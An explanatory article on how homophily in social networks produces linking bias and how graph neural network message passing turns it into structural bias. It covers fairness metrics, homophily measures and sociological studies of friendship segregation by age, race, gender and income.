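# Linking bias and structural bias in graph data: how homophily carries and amplifies sensitive attributes

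## What linking bias and structural bias mean

Linking bias and structural bias are terms from research on fairness in machine learning. Both concern data about relationships, such as friendships on a social platform or co-authorship among scientists. Linking bias means that who has ties with whom depends on a personal characteristic such as age, ethnicity or region. Structural bias arises later, when a model learns by passing information along those ties, which makes what it learns reflect that characteristic more strongly. Its predictions can then differ between young and old, or between regions, even though the model was not given anyone's age or address. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, list credit scoring, predicting reoffending and recommender systems among the uses of such models.

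### A network of six friends

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For example, the nodes could be six users of a social platform and the edges their friendships. Ana, Ben and Chloe are under 30, and Dan, Eva and Filip are over 50. The three younger users are all friends with one another, as are the three older users, and Chloe is also friends with Dan, which makes seven edges. Each node also has features, which are numbers that describe the person, such as weekly hours online, or a 1 for people who use a certain video app and a 0 for everybody else.

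A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that should not drive a decision, in this case age. Researchers choose the attribute to suit the case. In *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use five common test datasets, where the sensitive attribute is nationality for basketball players, gender for bank clients, age for credit card users, race for census respondents and region for users of Pokec, a Slovak social network.

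Six of the seven friendships join two people of the same age group. This is homophily, the tendency of people, or nodes in a graph, to connect with others like themselves.

A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that represents each node by a list of numbers, a vector, and builds that vector by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. The repeated step is message passing. Each node collects its neighbours' vectors, averages them together with its own, and takes the result as its new vector. In its simplest form the step is

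$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l+1)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(v)|+1}\sum_{u\,\in\,\mathcal{N}(v)\cup\{v\}} \mathbf{h}_u^{(l)}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the vectors at round zero are the features. A working GNN also multiplies the average by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Many GNNs replace the plain mean with a weighted sum in which a neighbour with many ties counts for less. After one round Ana's vector contains something of Ben and Chloe. After two rounds it contains something of Dan, whom Ana has never met.

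The model uses the final vectors to make predictions. In node classification, it predicts a label for each person, such as an interest or a credit risk. In link prediction, it predicts which pairs with no edge in the data are connected or will be, as in friend recommendation. To see what the edges contribute, researchers compare a GNN with a no-graph model, an ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that uses only each node's own features.

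### Two measures of unequal prediction

Let $\hat{y}$ be a model's yes-or-no prediction for a person, $y$ the true answer and $s$ the person's group. The parity gap is the difference between the two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |p_0 - p_1|, \qquad p_g = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ (0 or 1) that gets a positive prediction.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants under 30 and 45 of 100 applicants over 50. The parity gap is 15 percentage points.

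The opportunity gap is the same difference, but it counts only the people whose true answer is positive:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1|, \qquad q_g = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\ y=1)$$

Suppose 80 of the younger applicants and 50 of the older ones would repay, and the model approves 56 (70%) of those 80 and 40 (80%) of those 50. The opportunity gap is then 10 points. It favours the older applicants, whereas the parity gap favoured the younger. Both formulas take the absolute value, so a published gap does not show which group had the lower rate.

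The two measures can also differ for a model that makes no mistakes. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 younger and 50 older applicants, which gives an opportunity gap of zero and a parity gap of 30 points. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, report the complaint that enforcing parity often severely reduces a model's usefulness, and they note that equal opportunity allows a perfect classifier. But the opportunity gap assumes that the true labels are fair. If past discrimination shaped who counts as a good borrower, a model can reproduce that discrimination and still have an opportunity gap of zero.

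The size of the gap between groups also depends on whether it is measured in decisions or scores. If a model gives every younger applicant a 51% chance of repaying and every older applicant 49%, and the lender approves anyone above 50%, the gap in decisions is 100 percentage points and the gap in average scores is 2. Kariotakis and Konar use decisions for node classification, and with more than two groups they report the largest gap between any two. For link prediction they use scores, because a recommender ranks candidates and has no natural cut-off. The gap is then the absolute difference between the average predicted probability of an edge for pairs from the same group and the average for mixed pairs.

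### The two definitions

In *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, a survey of methods for estimating how a prediction would change if some fact were different, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023) name two biases that graphs have in addition to those in tabular data. They attribute linking bias to nodes' preferences about whom to connect with. For example, young people on social networks tend to befriend people of similar age. They attribute structural bias to the spread of information between nodes, which can amplify the sensitive information each node holds. The cause they have in mind is the averaging step, which makes a node's vector more like its neighbours' vectors. When friends mostly share a group, the vectors within a group grow more alike and those of different groups move apart, so predictions from these vectors correlate with the group.

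"Preference" is too narrow a word for the first definition, because people also befriend whoever happens to share their classroom or office. In some of the datasets that Lu and colleagues use, the edges don't represent choices at all. The Credit dataset connects card users with similar spending and repayment, and the Income dataset connects census records with similar features. These edges can still correlate with age or race, and that is enough for linking bias, whatever the reason.

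### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

The obvious precaution is to leave the sensitive attribute out of the features. Suppose the platform deletes everyone's age and keeps a single feature, whether the person uses the video app. Ana and Ben use it, Chloe does not. Among the older users only Dan does. One round of averaging, with the formula above, gives these values:

| Person | Age group (deleted) | Uses the app | After one round of averaging |
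|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | under 30 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ben | under 30 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Chloe | under 30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dan | over 50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Eva | over 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Filip | over 50 | 0 | 0.33 |

Guessing "under 30" for every app user and "over 50" for everyone else gets four of the six age groups right from the original feature, missing Chloe and Dan. After averaging, splitting the averaged values at one half gets all six right, even though the data never included an age column. Averaging corrects the two errors because all of Chloe's friends use the app and none of Dan's do.

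The app feature was already slightly skewed towards young users before the averaging, and such features are common. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025) found that housing status, guarantors and length of residence are all distributed differently for men and women in a German credit dataset, so deleting gender still leaves some information about it in the data. The friendships can also carry information about age when the features have no connection to it. If all six users had random numbers as features, Ana and Ben would still have identical vectors after one round, because they have exactly the same circle (each other and Chloe). The same holds for Eva and Filip. A classifier that learns from Ana's label would then make the same prediction for Ben. *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2024) uses this to isolate the contribution of the edges, by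 running a GNN over the real edges with randomly initialised features.

A graph's adjacency matrix is the table that records which nodes have an edge between them. In their survey *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023) observe that this matrix often encodes the sensitive attribute, which happens when a node's neighbours overwhelmingly share one value of it. Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary (2022), in *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs*, count this implicit encoding among the main challenges of the field.

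The same difficulty affects methods that change the attribute instead of deleting it. Guo and colleagues describe NIFTY, which flips each person's sensitive attribute in the features and trains the model to produce similar vectors before and after the flip. Apart from some random perturbation, the edges stay the same. If NIFTY flips Ana's age to over 50, her friends are still Ben and Chloe, who are both under 30. Guo and colleagues point out that a plain flip gives a true counterfactual only if the attribute doesn't affect the other features or the edges, and in most situations it does.

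### Other uses of the same two terms

These definitions won't always match those in other papers, because several research groups use the same words for different things.

*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the most influential formal definition of structural bias. The paper aims to clean a graph before any particular model is applied to it. It starts with two artificial networks, each of 500 men and 500 women. In the first, the features differed strongly by gender and the edges were random. Spreading the features along the edges shrank the difference between men and women, because each person's features were averaged with those of a mixed set of neighbours. In the second, the features had the same distribution for both genders, but the edges depended on gender. Men with the highest feature values formed one dense community, women with the lowest values formed another, and everyone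 else formed a third. Spreading the features made men and women differ, because the high-valued men were averaged mostly with one another and stayed high, the low-valued women stayed low, and the rest drifted towards the middle.

The second network is a somewhat special case because its edges depend on feature values as well as gender. In a network of that size, edges based on gender alone would have left the two groups' averages close together, because the features did not differ between the groups to begin with. The experiment shows that edges can create a group difference where the features had none, but not that homophily by itself will do so.

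From these cases Dong and colleagues drew their definition: a graph has structural bias if, after its features have spread along its edges, any feature has a different distribution in the two groups. To measure it they spread the feature matrix $\mathbf{X}$ over several rounds at once,

$$\mathbf{R} = (\beta_1 \mathbf{P} + \beta_2 \mathbf{P}^2 + \dots + \beta_H \mathbf{P}^H)\,\mathbf{X}$$

where $\mathbf{P}$ performs one round of averaging and the weights $\beta$ give nearby nodes more influence than distant ones. They then compute, for each feature, how far one would on average have to move one group's values to turn them into the other's (the Wasserstein-1 distance), and take the mean over all features. Nothing in the formula depends on training. Dong and colleagues fix a generic form of message passing in advance, which lets them treat the result as a measure of the data.

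Dai and colleagues credit their definition of structural bias to *EDITS* but word it differently. In their version, structural bias exists when propagation *promotes* the difference between groups. The change in wording matters for the first artificial network, where propagation reduced a large difference without erasing it, because each node keeps part of its own value. That graph has structural bias under the original definition but not under Dai and colleagues' version.

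Other authors apply the term to the edges alone. Yang and colleagues use "structure bias" for differences in connection patterns between groups, and treat the amplification by a GNN as a further effect. Lee and colleagues use "structure bias" for the tendency of similar people to form ties, which is the same as linking bias, and coin "potential bias" for what message passing adds when features and edges interact. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck*, identify three sources of bias: the features, the graph structure, and the diffusion of information across the graph.

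These senses can rank the same datasets in opposite orders, as figures from Lee and colleagues show. In their version of the Pokec network, 95.6% of friendships join users of the same region. In a Twitter network of basketball players, 72.9% of ties join players who are both American or both foreign. Judged by its edges, Pokec is more biased. But Lee and colleagues also report a score, taken from Dong and colleagues and again called structure bias, that measures the difference between groups after the features have spread. The basketball network scores 5.898 and Pokec 0.248. The players' raw features already differed far more by nationality than the Pokec users' did by region (4.148 against 0.142 on the matching score), and this explains most of the gap after the features spread.

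Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, widen the term "structural bias" further, to any disadvantage a group has because of its position in the network. For a measure of a node's position, such as its number of ties, they subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the overall average. If two groups of equal size have 12 and 8 friends per person, the bias in the number of ties is (12 − 8)/10, or 0.4. Their list of twelve measures also includes how close a person is to everyone else, how many shortest paths run through that person, how easily information reaches them on a random walk, and assortativity, a standard measure of homophily. They define the term this broadly because, in their link prediction experiments, methods designed for fairness remained sensitive to the other properties even when homophily was held constant.

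"Linking bias" has an older meaning from research on social media data. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) uses it for cases in which a network built from users' connections, activities or interactions misrepresents how those users behave. For example, the network of declared friends on a platform can look quite unlike the network of people who actually write to each other. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the example of highly active users who look central in a platform's network, while people with a rich social life offline and few online contacts look marginal. Linking bias in this sense need not involve sensitive attributes. If young people in a town befriended only each other, an accurate record of the town's friendships would have no linking bias in the older sense but a great deal in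 the sense of Guo and colleagues.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues still quote the older definition of linking bias and illustrate it with the finding that younger people are more closely connected than older generations. A year later, Guo and colleagues cite them for both terms, but with the new meaning. Zhimeng Guo, Hui Liu and Suhang Wang co-wrote both surveys.

From here on, linking bias means that the edges depend on a sensitive attribute, however the edges arose. Structural bias means the bias that arises when information spreads along edges and strengthens the trace of that attribute, which is close to the wording of Dai and colleagues. Linking bias is a property of the data, so anyone with the list of friendships and the ages can measure it before choosing a model, and the choice of model does not change it. Structural bias depends on both the data and the method. A model that ignores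 the graph produces no structural bias when it predicts something about the six friends, even though six of their seven friendships join people of the same age.

This is why the no-graph model is the natural comparison. If it has a parity gap of 5 points and a GNN has a gap of 12 on the same people, 5 points come from the features and the edges add the other 7. Some of those 7 points may come from the edges helping the GNN predict the true labels. If the labels differ between the groups, a more accurate model can have a wider parity gap for that reason alone. The opportunity gap, which compares only people with the same true label, gives a partial check.

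## How ties come to follow a sensitive attribute

Six of the seven friendships among Ana, Ben and the others join people of the same age group, but that count does not show why. They may prefer friends of their own age, or they may have met at a school or an office where everybody was about their age. Chance also accounts for part of it. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six people, 6 are in the same age group, so seven friendships placed at random would include about three such pairs.

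### What chance alone produces

Suppose 90% of a large population belongs to one group and 10% to another, and people form ties without regard to group. Both ends of an edge are then in the majority with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and in the minority with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 82% of edges join two people of the same group. If the groups were equal in size, 50% of edges would. The share of same-group ties also differs between the groups, at about 90% for a majority member and only about 10% for a minority member.

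In *Birds of a Feather*, a review of sociological research on networks, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define baseline homophily as the similarity that comes from the make-up of the pool of possible contacts, and inbreeding homophily as any similarity beyond that. They warn against attributing inbreeding homophily to preference alone, because it also includes sorting by schools, clubs and workplaces. It can even come from a different attribute. If people choose friends by education, and education differs between ethnic groups, their friendships will divide by ethnicity too.

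The baseline depends on whom the researcher counts as a possible tie, and in a small group one person can change it noticeably. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026), a study of ties in school classes, counts only the classmates a pupil could have named, which leaves out the pupil. In a class of 20 with four pupils from the same minority, each of the four can choose from 19 classmates, three of whom (16%) belong to that minority. Including the pupil would raise the baseline to 20%.

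### Measures of homophily

The simplest measure is the same-group edge share, the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same sensitive attribute:

$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : s_u = s_v\}|}{|E|}$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $s_u$ is the group of node $u$. A value of 82% means nothing until the reader knows the group sizes, as the 90/10 population shows.

A correction that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1958 works group by group. Let $H_g$ be the share of group $g$'s ties that stay within the group and $w_g$ the group's share of the population. Coleman's index is

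$$IH_g = \frac{H_g - w_g}{1 - w_g}$$

The index is 0 when the group mixes at random and 1 when all its ties are internal. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, compare a group that makes up 95% of a population with one that makes up 5%, each with 96% of its friendships inside the group. The index is 0.20 for the large group and 0.96 for the small one. They also describe an American high school in which 51% of students were white and 38% were Black. Both groups had 85% of their friendships within the group, so the index is 0.69 for white students and 0.76 for Black students.

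Assortativity, which Marey and colleagues use as their measure of homophily, gives one number for the whole network:

$$r = \frac{h - \sum_g a_g^2}{1 - \sum_g a_g^2}$$

where $a_g$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to group $g$. The sum is the same-group share that would result from cutting every edge in half and joining the halves at random. The six friends have 14 edge ends, seven in each age group, so the sum is 0.5 and the assortativity is (6/7 − 1/2)/(1/2), or 0.71. Negative values mean that people mostly have ties outside their group.

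A network's overall homophily can still describe few of its members. Local homophily is one person's share of same-group ties, $h_v = s_v / k_v$, where $k_v$ is the number of ties and $s_v$ the number that stay within the group. It is 1 for Ana and 2/3 for Chloe. When a person has few ties, it can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.5 or 1 for someone with two friends. Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, also compute it over all edges within two steps of a person. In the Pokec network, where about 96% of friendships stay within a region, they found many neighbourhoods where the share was far from 96%.

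### The two-block random graph

To see how these measures behave, it helps to have a network whose homophily is known in advance. In the two-block random graph, a simple case of the stochastic block model, each pair of people from the same group has a tie with probability $p$, and each mixed pair has one with probability $q$, independently of all other pairs. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, define homophily in this model as $p > q$. If one group makes up a fraction $w$ of a large population, random mixing gives a same-group edge share of $W = w^2 + (1-w)^2$, and the model gives

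$$h = \frac{pW}{pW + q(1-W)}$$

*Friendship Formation by Race and Abilities*, a study of school friendships, estimates that the probability of a friendship is about 1% for two white or two Black students in the same school, and a quarter of that for a Black and a white student. With $p$ = 1% and $q$ = 0.25%, a student in a school of 1,000 with two equal groups has on average about 5 friends from the same group and 1.25 from the other. The table compares this case with random mixing, for equal and unequal groups.

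| Group sizes | Ratio of p to q | Same-group edge share | Same-group ties of a person in the smaller group | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 82% | 10% | 0 |
| 50/50 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 90/10 | 4 | 95% | 31% | 0.28 |

The raw share of same-race friendships is higher in a 90/10 school where students ignore race (82%) than in an evenly split school where same-race pairs are four times as likely to be friends (80%). Assortativity corrects for this, but it does not determine the ratio of $p$ to $q$. A ratio of four gives an assortativity of 0.60 in the evenly split school and 0.28 in a 90/10 school. With that ratio, a minority student in the 90/10 school has few same-race classmates to befriend and ends up with about 3 friends, against about 9 for a majority student. The minority then holds less than 4% of the edge ends, so joining the ends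 at random would put 93% of edges within groups.

Real schools show the same tendency in a milder form. Currarini, Jackson and Pin found that students in very small groups had about 6 friends each, while students in groups that made up nearly the whole school had more than 8.

### Where people meet

Most ties begin in places where people are already sorted. McPherson and colleagues cite research in which 88% of third-graders' friendships were with children in their own grade, so friends are close in age whatever the children want. Employers sort by race as well. In one national survey, 34% of American workplaces had only white staff.

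The attribute that ties follow depends on the setting in which they form. Colleagues tend to be more mixed by race and religion than other contacts, but more alike in sex and education, because jobs divide along those lines. Families mix sexes and generations, but seldom races or religions. Clubs and associations separate men from women. According to McPherson and colleagues, a man who belongs to one has on average 37 fellow members, of whom 8 are women, while a woman has 29, of whom 4 are men. A network of colleagues and a network of relatives from the same town could therefore have strong linking bias for different attributes.

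### Separating choice from opportunity

Sociologists distinguish induced homophily, the similarity that comes from which contacts are available, from choice homophily, the similarity people add by choosing among those contacts. If most teachers are women and most bankers are men, most people in both jobs will have work friends mainly of their own sex, even if nobody considers sex when making friends. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice because people also choose their workplaces and clubs.

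Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, used the email records of 30,396 students and staff at an American university to study how similarity affects which ties form. They reconstructed the network for each of 210 days, counting two people as connected if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. For every pair, they counted how many of six attributes matched: gender, age, status, field, year, and whether both or neither came from the United States. They estimated how each additional match changed the odds that an unconnected pair would connect the next day.

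Among all pairs, each shared attribute multiplied the odds of a tie by 1.89, so people alike in all six attributes were about 50 times as likely to connect as people alike in none. The factor fell to 1.26 for pairs with a common contact and to 1.03 for pairs who already belonged to the same group. Kossinets and Watts inferred group membership from at least 140 shared mass emails in a semester. Similarity varied about as much within the groups as across the university, so uniform groups do not explain the drop.

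Similar people were also much more likely to end up in the same groups, which complicates what looks like a strong case for opportunity. Among pairs who shared no group in the autumn, each matching attribute multiplied the odds of sharing one in the spring by 2.60. The records do not show whether people joined groups to meet others like themselves, and they do not include race or income, on which preferences may be stronger. Similarity had little effect on whether ties lasted, as each match lowered the odds of losing contact by only 3%. Studies of schoolchildren that McPherson and colleagues review found a clearer effect, with friendships between children of different races or sexes more likely to end.

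Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school*, had no record of who met whom, so they inferred it from the number of friends students had. Their data came from 84 American high schools, where students had named up to five friends of each sex. In their model, a school is like a party at which students keep meeting people until another friend is no longer worth the time. A student with $s$ friends from the same group and $d$ from other groups gets the benefit

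$$U = (s + \gamma d)^{\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ is the worth of a friend from another group when one from the same group is worth 1, and $\alpha$, also below 1, makes each further friend worth a little less. If $\gamma$ is low, students who mostly meet their own group gain more from staying and collect more friends. How steeply the number of friends rises with the share of same-group meetings therefore reveals $\gamma$. A second parameter, $\beta$, captures meetings that depart from chance. A group that makes up a fraction $m$ of the people at the party meets its own members at the rate $m^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 1$ means no bias.

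| Group | Worth of a friend from another group (γ) | Meeting bias (β) | Same-group share of meetings if the group is half the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.90 | 7 | 91% |
| Black | 0.55 | 7.5 | 91% |
| Hispanic | 0.65 | 2.5 | 76% |
| White | 0.75 | 1 | 50% |

By these estimates, Asian students had little preference for one another but met one another far more often than chance would predict, while white students preferred one another but showed no meeting bias. In the earlier paper, the three economists explain why preference alone cannot account for the data. The groups' shares of the party add up to 100%, so if one group's share exceeds its share of the school, another's must fall short. Yet nearly all groups in the 84 schools had at least as many same-race friendships as their numbers would predict.

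This reasoning relies on the assumption that students befriend everyone they meet. In the estimates, a student who turned down classmates of another race would look the same as one who never met them, so some of the "meeting bias" may be choice. Currarini, Matheson and Redondo (2016) later built a model in which people decide whether to look for contacts only within their own group, so the bias in meetings is itself a choice.

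Meetings between students were more racially biased in schools with over 1,000 students, where there are more clubs and classes in which to separate. Moody (2001) points out that when a school district gathers its minority students in one large school, it usually allows the most friendships between races but also gives each group more chance to keep to itself.

Preferences also vary within a group. In a study of German adolescents, *What drives ethnic homophily* found that students who identified strongly with their ethnic group befriended others who did too, and excluded members of the group who identified with it only weakly. A single $\gamma$ for each group averages over these differences.

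### Friends of friends

About 60% of the new ties in the email network joined two people who already shared a contact. This is called triadic closure because the new tie completes a triangle. The two-block random graph has few triangles because it draws each edge independently, so the effect of closure on homophily needs a separate calculation.

If two groups are the same size and 75% of each person's ties are within their own group, a friend of a friend is in the same group as that person with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, since both steps must stay inside the group or both must cross over. This is higher than the 50% for a random stranger but lower than the 75% for existing friends. Whether triadic closure, in which friends of friends become friends, strengthens homophily therefore depends on whether the new ties are compared with random ties or with existing ones.

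Abebe and colleagues prove that in a large two-block graph, linking a random pair of people with a common friend raises the share of mixed edges if and only if ties are more likely within groups than between them ($p > q$). This happens because many of the similar people around a person in a divided network are already friends with that person, so the remaining friends of friends are more often from the other group than existing friends are. They also prove that in a network with homophily, linking two people at random would mix the groups more than linking friends of friends.

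*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) models a network in which people also choose their ties. A person finds a candidate through a friend with probability $c$ and at random otherwise, accepts a candidate from the same group with probability $s$ and one from the other group with probability $1-s$, and drops an old tie for each new one. With equal groups and $s$ = 0.7, 70% of ties would end up within groups if all candidates came at random. If half come through friends, the model settles at 75%. At that point, 62.5% of the candidates met through friends and 50% of the others share the person's group, an average of 56.25%. Acceptance then produces 0.5625 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39 same-group ties for every 0.4375 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13 mixed ones, or three to one, which keeps the share at 75%. If every candidate comes through a friend, even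 a moderate preference splits the network into two groups with no ties between them.

Abebe and colleagues object that this builds homophily into triadic closure. When they changed the model so that all open triangles were equally likely to close, closure reduced segregation. *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* reports the same moderating effect when people choose among friends of friends without bias, but when people applied their bias to that choice, closure made no difference to networks that were already homophilous. The disagreement is therefore over how selective people are about friends of friends. In the email data they were selective, with a factor of 1.26 for each matching attribute, but much less so than over all pairs.

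Asikainen and colleagues also fitted their model to real networks, to estimate how much weaker people's preferences could be than the homophily in their ties suggests. Preferences could be up to 60% weaker in a network of political blogs and in the largest of 100 university Facebook networks. That is an upper limit, reached only if every tie forms through a friend. The fit also assumes that the networks have settled and that nothing else, such as shared classes, affects who forms ties. In the model, early divisions can also last, because a network that has split may stay split after people's preferences weaken.

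### When friends become alike

Similarity can also follow from a tie. Two friends may come to share a taste in music or a political view because they talk to each other. But friendship cannot change a person's age or country of birth, so any excess of same-age ties must come from the way people form and drop ties. Kossinets and Watts could leave influence out of their study because the attributes they used were fixed or hardly changed within a year.

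A single snapshot of a network cannot show whether friends share opinions and habits because they influenced each other or because they chose friends who were already similar. Centola and Van de Rijt (2014), in *Choosing Your Network*, recall Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton's finding that friends influenced each other's beliefs, but that the evidence for people choosing similar friends varied by situation. In studies that followed adolescents over time, reviewed by McPherson and colleagues, friends resembled each other in school achievement and marijuana use mainly because similar teenagers had become friends. In a university network, Jackson, Nei and Snowberg found little evidence that students grew more alike in attitudes to risk, altruism or study habits. Some apparent agreement is also mistaken, because people tend to assume that their friends share their views and seldom discuss their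 differences.

Political affiliation is a harder case than age or ethnicity. If friends on a platform mostly support the same party, the network has linking bias because its edges depend on politics. But part of that dependence may have arisen after the friendships began.

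## How strongly real social networks divide by group

Gender divides teenagers' friendships far more than race does, although the raw shares of same-group ties can hide this. McMillan (2022), in *Strong and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks*, analysed 153 networks of American adolescents. Students were 1.14 times as likely to name a peer as a friend if the two were of the same race, and 3.75 times as likely if they were of the same gender.

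About 85% of these students were white. In a school with that make-up, 72% of random friendships would join two students of the same race, and a factor of 1.14 raises this only to 75%. In a school with equal numbers of boys and girls, half of random friendships would join students of the same gender, and a factor of 3.75 raises this to 79%. The two same-group shares differ by only four points, even though gender has a much larger effect.

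The factor of 1.14 is also much smaller than the factor of four for Black and white students in *Friendship Formation by Race and Abilities*. One reason is that McMillan used an exponential random graph model, which estimates several causes of ties at once. It attributes some same-race friendships to other causes, such as the tendency to befriend friends of friends, and counts only the remainder as an effect of race. This suits a study of what students prefer. But a GNN averages over all of a person's ties, whatever caused them, so the uncorrected share of same-race ties better reflects what the model receives.

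Kretschmer, Leszczensky and McMillan (2024), in *Strong ties, strong homophily?*, applied the same kind of model to 638 school networks of more than 20,000 students in England, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden. In the largest of their three datasets, students were 15% more likely to have a close friendship with a classmate of their own ethnicity than with other classmates, and 8% more likely to have a weaker tie. Religion and parents' occupational status also divided friendships in that dataset. Status was the least consistent of the four attributes, and in nine German schools it had no detectable effect on weaker ties.

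Kretschmer and colleagues could use the gender model for only 74% to 84% of the networks in each dataset, compared with 82% to 96% for the other attributes, mainly because the excluded classes had almost no ties between boys and girls. Children's friendships also divide by age, as the figures from McPherson and colleagues showed, because schools sort pupils into grades.

### Ethnicity and gender on Facebook

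School surveys record a handful of friends per student because they usually limit how many a student may name. Facebook friend lists also include acquaintances, former classmates and relatives. In *Sources of Segregation in Social Networks*, Hofstra, Corten and colleagues (2017) used these lists to measure ethnic and gender segregation among such weaker ties. Their data covered 2,800 Dutch adolescents with more than a million Facebook friends in total, or over 350 each on average.

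Members of the ethnic majority had highly segregated networks, as expected from their numbers alone, but the adolescents' surroundings mattered too. In a later summary, *Segregation in Social Networks on Facebook*, Hofstra reports that Facebook networks were segregated where schools, neighbourhoods and associations were. This is because people mostly add friends they have already met offline. Even a platform without friend suggestions or ranking would therefore start with much of the linking bias of its users' towns.

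The largest measurement so far concerns gender. Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Gender Social Ties around the World*, analysed 1.38 trillion ties among 1.8 billion Facebook users in nearly 200 countries and territories. The users were Bailey and colleagues' count of people aged 18 to 65 who had been active in the 30 days before 9 January 2025. The map in Social Capital Lab's *Cross-Gender Friending Ratio* plots their measure:

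$$\text{CGFR} = \frac{\text{share of women among men's friends}}{\text{share of women among women's friends}}$$

If 40% of men's friends and 60% of women's friends are women, the ratio of the two shares is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. The measure corrects for group size because both shares come from the same location. In a region where only 40% of users are women and nobody considers gender when choosing friends, both shares would be 40% and the ratio would still be 1.

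Bailey and colleagues found homophily by gender nearly everywhere. Countries with fewer friendships between men and women tend to score worse on existing measures of gender disparity. Within a country, support for treating men and women equally is higher in regions with more of these friendships.

### Income and education

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, studied the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, about 82% of the US population in that age group. They split people at the median of an index of socioeconomic status (SES), which combines measures such as educational attainment and average neighbourhood income.

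If friendships ignored status and everyone had equally many friends, 50% of a low-SES person's friends would be high-SES, since each group is half of the population. The actual figure is 38.8%, which gives a Coleman index of 0.22 for low-SES people. That is well below the 0.69 and 0.76 for white and Black students in the high school that Currarini, Jackson and Pin describe. The 50% baseline slightly understates the division because high-SES people make more friends. Chetty and colleagues estimate that high-SES people would make up about 55% of low-SES people's friends if status played no role.

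To find out where the shortfall comes from, Chetty and colleagues assigned friendships to the six settings in which people had formed them: high schools, colleges, workplaces, neighbourhoods, religious groups and recreational groups. They then separated *exposure*, the share of high-SES people in a group, from *friending bias*:

$$\text{friending bias} = 1 - \frac{\text{high-SES share of the friends a person makes in the group}}{\text{high-SES share of the group's members}}$$

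For example, if 40% of a neighbourhood's residents are high-SES but high-SES people make up only 33% of the friends a low-SES resident makes there, friending bias is about 0.17. This is the average for low-SES people in American neighbourhoods, and it is the highest average among the six settings. In religious groups the average is −0.03, so low-SES members befriend high-SES members slightly more often than expected from the high-SES share of the group.

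The setting itself seems to affect friending bias, since members of religious groups showed much more of it in every other setting than in their religious groups. Greater openness to friends of a different status therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the lower bias in these groups. Religious groups still produce few friendships across class lines overall, because rich and poor tend to belong to different congregations.

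Chetty and colleagues then calculated how an average low-SES person's friendships would change if their circumstances were matched, one step at a time, to those of an average high-SES person. Based on averages for the six settings, about 42% of the low-SES person's friends are high-SES, compared with 77% of the high-SES person's friends.

| Circumstances of the low-SES person | High-SES share of friends |
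|---|---|
| As observed | 42% |
| Makes friends in the same mix of settings as a high-SES person | 46% |
| Also belongs to groups with the same share of high-SES members | 61% |
| Also befriends high-SES members at the same rate | 77% |

Slightly more than half of the gap therefore comes from where people are, and the rest from whom they befriend there. This split depends on how large a "group" is. If a school teaches rich and poor students in separate classrooms, Chetty and colleagues count the effect as friending bias, because they measure exposure for the school as a whole. For example, Walter Payton and Evanston Township, two large high schools in the Chicago area, have similar shares of students from families above the median, but friending bias is much higher at Evanston. Payton admits students by an entrance exam, whereas Evanston takes everyone in its area. Chetty and colleagues suggest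 that Evanston's students differ more in academic preparation and end up in separate classes.

Britain appears less divided than the United States. *Social Capital in the United Kingdom* (Harris, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) used Facebook data on 20.5 million adults. An earlier version reported that people below the median socioeconomic status (SES) had 47% of their friendships with people above it, which gives a Coleman index of 0.06, about a quarter of the American value. The comparison is rough because the British and American studies cover different ages and probably rank status differently. The 2025 version also stresses that low-SES people have far fewer high-SES friends than high-SES people do. Both findings can be true, because richer people's friends need not be as evenly split as poorer people's.

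### Pokec and the NBA network

Research on fair GNNs relies heavily on three much smaller graphs. Two of them, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, are parts of the Pokec network. Their sensitive attribute is region, and the label to predict is the user's field of work. The third is the Twitter network of 403 NBA players from the 2016–17 season. Its sensitive attribute is nationality (American or overseas), and its label is whether a player's salary is above the median.

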